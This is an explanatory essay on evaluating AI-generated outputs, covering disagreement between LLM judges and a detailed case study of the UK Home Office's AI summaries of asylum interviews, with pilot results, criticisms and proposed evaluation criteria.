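A single number is useful for comparing versions of a system, provided that the cases, criteria and judge stay the same. A judge that is too generous will usually be generous to both versions. In the comparison by Rao and Callison-Burch, the two judges gave different scores but ranked the three research systems in the same order:

| System | Score from Claude | Score from Gemini |
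|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch | 0.692 | 0.810 |
| OpenAI DeepResearch | 0.620 | 0.771 |
| Grok3 DeepSearch | 0.579 | 0.618 |

An evaluator who compared scores from different judges could rank the systems in the wrong order. OpenAI's system scored 0.771 with the Gemini judge, while Gemini DeepResearch scored only 0.692 with the Claude judge, yet both judges ranked Gemini DeepResearch higher.

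Small gaps are less reliable. The difference between the top two systems was statistically significant with Claude as the judge (p = 0.003) but not with Gemini (p = 0.219). The judges produced the same full ranking on only 15 of the 65 questions. A hospital can use an average over many cases to help choose between two versions, but the average is weak evidence of which version wrote the better summary for a particular patient.

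Developers can use the overall score to measure progress and the failed criteria to decide what to change. Rao and Callison-Burch had a small model review ten scientific papers and scored its reviews on ten criteria. Another model used the failures to rewrite the small model's instructions, and the average score rose from 0.47 to 0.85. When a different judge scored new reviews, the average rose less, from 0.58 to 0.74.

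Critical failures can increase even when the average score improves. Suppose an update raises the average share of criteria met from 90% to 93%, but the new version omits a drug allergy from four of 300 summaries, compared with one for the old version. The increase in omissions could be due to chance. Reviewing the four summaries would take less than an hour, and the hospital should do so before installing the update.

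## Applying the choice to summaries of asylum interviews

Since April 2026, UK Home Office caseworkers have had AI-written summaries of claimants' interviews to help them decide asylum claims. The transcripts can run to 50 pages or more. A wrong refusal can send someone back to persecution, and a caseworker who is short of time may not check the summary against the transcript.

### What the pilots measured

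The department tested the tool, called Asylum Case Summarisation, in 2024. The main evidence is the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025). The pilots took place in two decision-making units that were available to take part. In May and June, 60 caseworkers used the summaries and 15 worked without them. In September and October, 45 used the summaries and 15 did not. Across both periods, the caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it.

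| Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Time reviewing a transcript | 23 minutes less (32%) | Caseworkers' own logs |
| Summaries removed as inaccurate or incomplete | 9% | Specialists' review of every summary before use |
| Users who found the amount of information right | 42% | Survey with 26 respondents |
| Users not fully confident in the summaries | 23% | Apparently the same survey |
| Quality of decisions | Similar in both groups | Checks on a sample of decisions |

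If the 23 minutes saved is 32% of the usual time, caseworkers took about 72 minutes without the tool and 49 with it. In *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, Illingworth (2026) argues that these are minutes of reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. Caseworkers who already know the outline of a claim may also read the full transcript faster, which fits users' comments that the summary worked as a refresher. It isn't possible to tell from the logs whether caseworkers read the transcript carefully or skipped parts of it.

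The survey percentages represent very few people. Of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase, 26 replied, so 42% is 11 people and 23% is six. Even if those 26 were typical, the true share of users who lacked full confidence could be from about 9% to 44%. Only six people answered the second survey, and the department left their answers out of the analysis.

The 42% is also easy to misread. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system*, a 2025 news report, said less than half of the caseworkers thought the tool gave them the "correct information". But the survey result was about the *amount* of information, so the other 58% may have found the summaries accurate but too short or too long. Confidence doesn't measure accuracy either, because a caseworker who hasn't compared a summary with the transcript can't know what it left out.

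The 9% is the closest figure to an error rate, but it covers both incorrect statements and omissions, regardless of severity. It could include both a summary that misnamed a village and one that left out an account of torture. The evaluation also doesn't include the standard the specialists applied, so another team might have removed 3% or 20% of the same summaries.

### Why the decision check shows so little

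The department found no sign that the tool made decisions better or worse. Its reviewers checked a sample of decisions using Calibre, its system for recording quality assessments, and "sustained" a similar proportion in both groups. None of the reasons they gave for failing a decision concerned the tool.

But specialists had already removed the flawed 9% of summaries, and those cases went ahead in the usual way. The check therefore covers only summaries an expert had approved, and can't show what happens when a caseworker receives a flawed one.

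The pilot was probably too small to show this even if the flawed summaries had stayed in. If half of them had turned a good decision into a bad one, decision quality in the test group would have fallen by 4.5 percentage points. The evaluation doesn't give the sample size, but even if reviewers had checked all 429 logged cases, chance alone could have produced a difference of about 11 points between the two groups, assuming half of all decisions met the standard. If "sustained" meant only that the outcome was right, which is true of more decisions, that difference would be about six points.

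Calibre scores also have problems. John Tuckett, the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, examined them in *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026), which doesn't assess the pilots. He calculated that 54% of sampled decisions were satisfactory in the year to October 2025, while the department calculated 62% for the same period, and nobody could reconcile the figures. When senior caseworkers checked the technical specialists' work on decisions, they rated 38% of it satisfactory that year and 28% in the year to March 2025, a period that includes the pilots. Specialists of the same grade, though not necessarily the same people, screened the pilot summaries.

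With a baseline this low, finding that decisions were no worse than usual is weak reassurance. A caseworker can make the same bad decision whether they overlook an important fact in the transcript or the summary leaves it out.

### After the rollout

In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament dated 20 April, Alex Norris (2026), then the minister responsible, gave the pilot's 9% and 23% as the tool's error rates and said that the department had not yet rolled the tool out. In another answer with the same title eight days later, Norris said that the tool had become operational on 27 April and that arrangements for evaluation and feedback were still "being set out".

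That second question was about how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries from reaching caseworkers. There was no mention in the answer of a screening step like the one in the pilot. The department was therefore relying on a check of decisions made with screened summaries to support the use of summaries that appear to be unscreened.

Specialists later assessed a sample of 203 summaries between April and July and failed 22% of them, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, an October 2026 report by the Electronic Immigration Network. At a second stage, they examined 56 summaries and failed 30. If the second verdict replaces the first, the failure rate is 30 out of 203, or 15%.

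Both figures are higher than the pilot's 9%, but the standard was different. Illingworth quotes the department's description of its marking form, which has five criteria. A summary fails if specialists consider it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or give it 2 or less for consistency with the facts. The relevance criterion covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a summary can't fail because of a low relevance score.

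In the pilot, missing information was a reason to remove a summary. Under the new form, an omission counts towards failure only if a specialist decides it makes the summary useless for orientation. A summary could therefore pass if it outlined a claim clearly and accurately but left out the event that would decide it. This means the true rate of seriously flawed summaries could be higher than 22%. It could also be lower if specialists failed some summaries only for being unhelpful.

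*The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, the source of these figures, is by Open Rights Group, which campaigns against AI in immigration decisions. It objects that specialists checked only 0.3% of summaries. That percentage assumes about 70,000 cases in four months, more than the 62,171 awaiting a first decision in September 2025, so the true share is probably higher. But the precision of an estimate depends mainly on the number of summaries checked rather than their share of the total. A random sample of 203 would estimate the failure rate to within about six percentage points, though it would be far too small to compare languages or nationalities.

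### The department's safeguards and its critics

The department's main safeguard is the caseworker. According to Norris, caseworkers can't use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence first. Routine quality checks assess whether they considered every document the claimant submitted. In Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson says the department regularly monitors the tools' performance and has promised to publish updated evaluations. The article, from late October, reports that the Chief Inspector was considering whether to investigate.

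If caseworkers read every transcript closely, they should notice many of the summaries' mistakes. But they work under pressure. In Tuckett's 2025 survey, 84% of the 252 respondents to a question about managers' priorities said that senior managers put quantity first. The summaries in the pilot also had no references to the transcript, so a caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search for its source.

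*AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) is a briefing by an Open Rights Group campaigner and a co-author from SOAS University of London. They argue that a human signature on the decision doesn't solve the problem, because the tool shapes what the signer sees. They also say caseworkers don't have to check the summary against the transcript. This is compatible with the minister's answer, since a caseworker can read both documents without comparing them.

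Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) notes that nobody outside the department knows whether flawed summaries are more common for particular nationalities or languages, or for complex claims. The pilot found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it was too small to test other nationalities properly.

The most detailed criticism is Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a legal opinion that the group commissioned from three barristers and published in March. It argues on behalf of a campaigner, and no court has to follow it. The barristers consider that a decision may be unlawful if the summary left out relevant evidence and the caseworker relied on the summary without examining the transcript. They also conclude, as quoted in EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining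 asylum claims*, that claimants have a right to know about the tool and to see its output. Claimants can already get the transcript and recording of the interview, but not the summary.

The barristers also say the department should have measured how far the tool identified the material facts correctly or disregarded them, since caseworkers must assess those facts. This argument for targeted criteria is based on law as well as expert opinion.

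### Criteria for an interview summary

The criteria below are an untested illustration. They combine a check of every statement, a short must-pass list and a decision test.

In an invented case, a man tells his interviewer that he organised meetings for an opposition party. Police detained him twice, first in January and then in "March or April". He moved to his cousin's home in another city, but officers found him there three weeks later, and he left the country. The AI summary reports his party work, detentions in January and March, and subsequent flight abroad, but doesn't mention the cousin.

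For the first part, a specialist checks every statement in the summary against the transcript and grades each error by its likely effect. The department could adapt Calibre's existing definitions, in which a minor error wouldn't affect the outcome, a significant one seriously weakens the reasoning, and a critical one means nobody can rely on the outcome. In the invented case, the specialist would flag "March" as more certain than what the man said. This apparently minor error could lead a caseworker who later finds a document dated April to think the man had contradicted himself.

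The must-pass items come from the questions a caseworker has to answer. Under the Nationality and Borders Act 2022, the caseworker first decides, on the balance of probabilities, whether the claimant has a characteristic that could lead to persecution, such as a religion or political opinion, and fears persecution because of it. The caseworker then decides whether there is a reasonable likelihood that the claimant would face persecution without protection if returned. A person who could live safely elsewhere in their home country doesn't qualify as a refugee.

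| The summary must state | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|
| The reason for the feared persecution, and every reason if the claimant gave several | Does the claimant have a relevant characteristic? |
| What the claimant fears, and from whom | Do they fear persecution because of it? |
| The main past threats, arrests or harm, with dates no more certain than in the transcript | Is the account credible, and is persecution likely on return? |
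| Any attempt to get protection or to live elsewhere in the country | Would they be safe with official help or in another region? |
| The claimant's explanation of any apparent inconsistency | Is the account credible? |

If the interview didn't cover one of these points, the summary must say so, because a caseworker could otherwise misread the gap. The department could apply much of this list by changing its current form so that a low score for relevance counts as a failure.

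Before reading the summary, the specialist should write down the facts from the transcript for each item, since people and LLM judges both overlook omissions. Caseworkers, asylum lawyers and former claimants should help choose the items. Breaking down the results by language and nationality would show whether some groups get worse summaries.

Even with a list like this one, the summary cannot replace the transcript. The legal opinion quotes Lord Justice Sedley, who held that in asylum cases "everything capable of having a bearing has to be given the weight" it deserves. A remark that fits none of the five items may still matter when a caseworker compares it with a report on the claimant's country.

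### A decision test with no real claim at stake

The pilots did not show whether a flawed summary changes the decision when the caseworker also has the transcript. The department could test this with scripted interviews using actors, or with closed claims, if the claimants consent and their names are removed. Giving caseworkers bad summaries of live claims would be unethical. Scripts protect privacy, but they may be tidier than the account of a frightened person speaking through an interpreter.

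The test should use summaries as the tool produces them, including those a specialist would have removed. The department would assign caseworkers at random to read the transcript alone, the summary alone, or both, within their normal time limits. Each caseworker would record a finding on every legal question as well as the final decision, because comparing only the decisions would miss differences in reasoning. In the invented case, two caseworkers might both refuse the claim, one because she doubts the man was ever detained and the other because he thinks the man could have moved to another city.

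Caseworkers often make poor decisions from the full transcript, so a panel of experienced asylum specialists should also decide each case without time pressure. As in any decision test, each version needs several readers.

Much of the dispute between the department and its critics depends on how well the group that reads both the transcript and the summary decides. If its members decide as well as those who read only the transcript, even when the summary is seriously flawed, the human safeguard works under test conditions. If they repeat the summary's omissions, the instruction to read everything isn't enough. Caseworkers may read more carefully when they know they are taking part in a test, so a good result would be less conclusive than a bad one.

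### What each part would catch and miss

| Part | Would catch in the invented case | Could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Check of every statement | The false certainty about March | The missing move to another city |
| Must-pass items | The missing move, and the date if the specialist applies the third item strictly | An important fact that fits no item |
| Decision test | A finding that the man could have lived safely elsewhere | Rare errors, and errors that matter only for other claims |

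None of them would reveal a fault in the interview itself. If the interpreter mistranslated "cousin" as "colleague", an accurate summary would repeat the mistake. Tuckett's inspectors found interviewers who asked claimants to limit their answers and didn't explore material facts properly. If the interviewer never asked whether the man had tried to move, the summary can at most show that the subject didn't come up.

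Claimants could catch some of these faults, because they know what happened and what they meant. If the department showed them the summary, the man could point out that it omitted his cousin. Claimants have an interest in the outcome, but a caseworker can settle an objection about the summary by checking the transcript. Some claimants will be too frightened to object, or will have no lawyer to help them, so claimants' corrections would supplement the other checks without replacing them.

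Specialists could apply the first two parts to a random sample every month, but the third, the decision test, would take many hours of caseworkers' time. It would make sense to run that test before any wider use and again after a major change to the model or its instructions.

### Microsoft's advice on the order of checks

Microsoft gives developers similar advice about outputs that people act on. *Decide what to evaluate first* recommends first checking grounding, meaning whether the available information supports the output. If grounding fails, developers should correct it before they evaluate anything else. Once the output is grounded, they should check whether it supports the task. The guidance is general and doesn't discuss the Home Office's tool, which Open Rights Group says runs on a Microsoft platform.

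This order makes sense during development, since a summary that looks useful but contains an invented arrest is dangerous. It works less well for measuring a finished tool. If specialists stopped at the false certainty about March, they would never record the missing move, and the department would underestimate how often the tool omits information. They should complete both checks on every summary in the sample.

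Correcting an unsupported statement can also create an omission. Suppose the summary had mentioned the cousin but wrongly said that police arrested the man at his home. Deleting that sentence would remove the unsupported statement, but also the only reference to the move. The must-pass check therefore has to follow any correction, even if the summary passed it before.

Microsoft's *Define output requirements by experience type* starts with the action someone will take, then moves to what could go wrong and what must be true before anyone relies on the output. The same reasoning leads from the legal test for refugees to the five must-pass items. Microsoft's own four requirements for summaries cover unsupported content, mislabelled decisions and hidden uncertainty, but none requires the summary to keep the facts that matter most.

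The companion page goes further and advises developers to defer any issue that isn't visible in the output. An omission usually isn't visible, because the summary of the man's interview reads well without mentioning the cousin. But the page also includes a check for required content, so a developer who followed the advice could still catch the omission by requiring the five items from the start.
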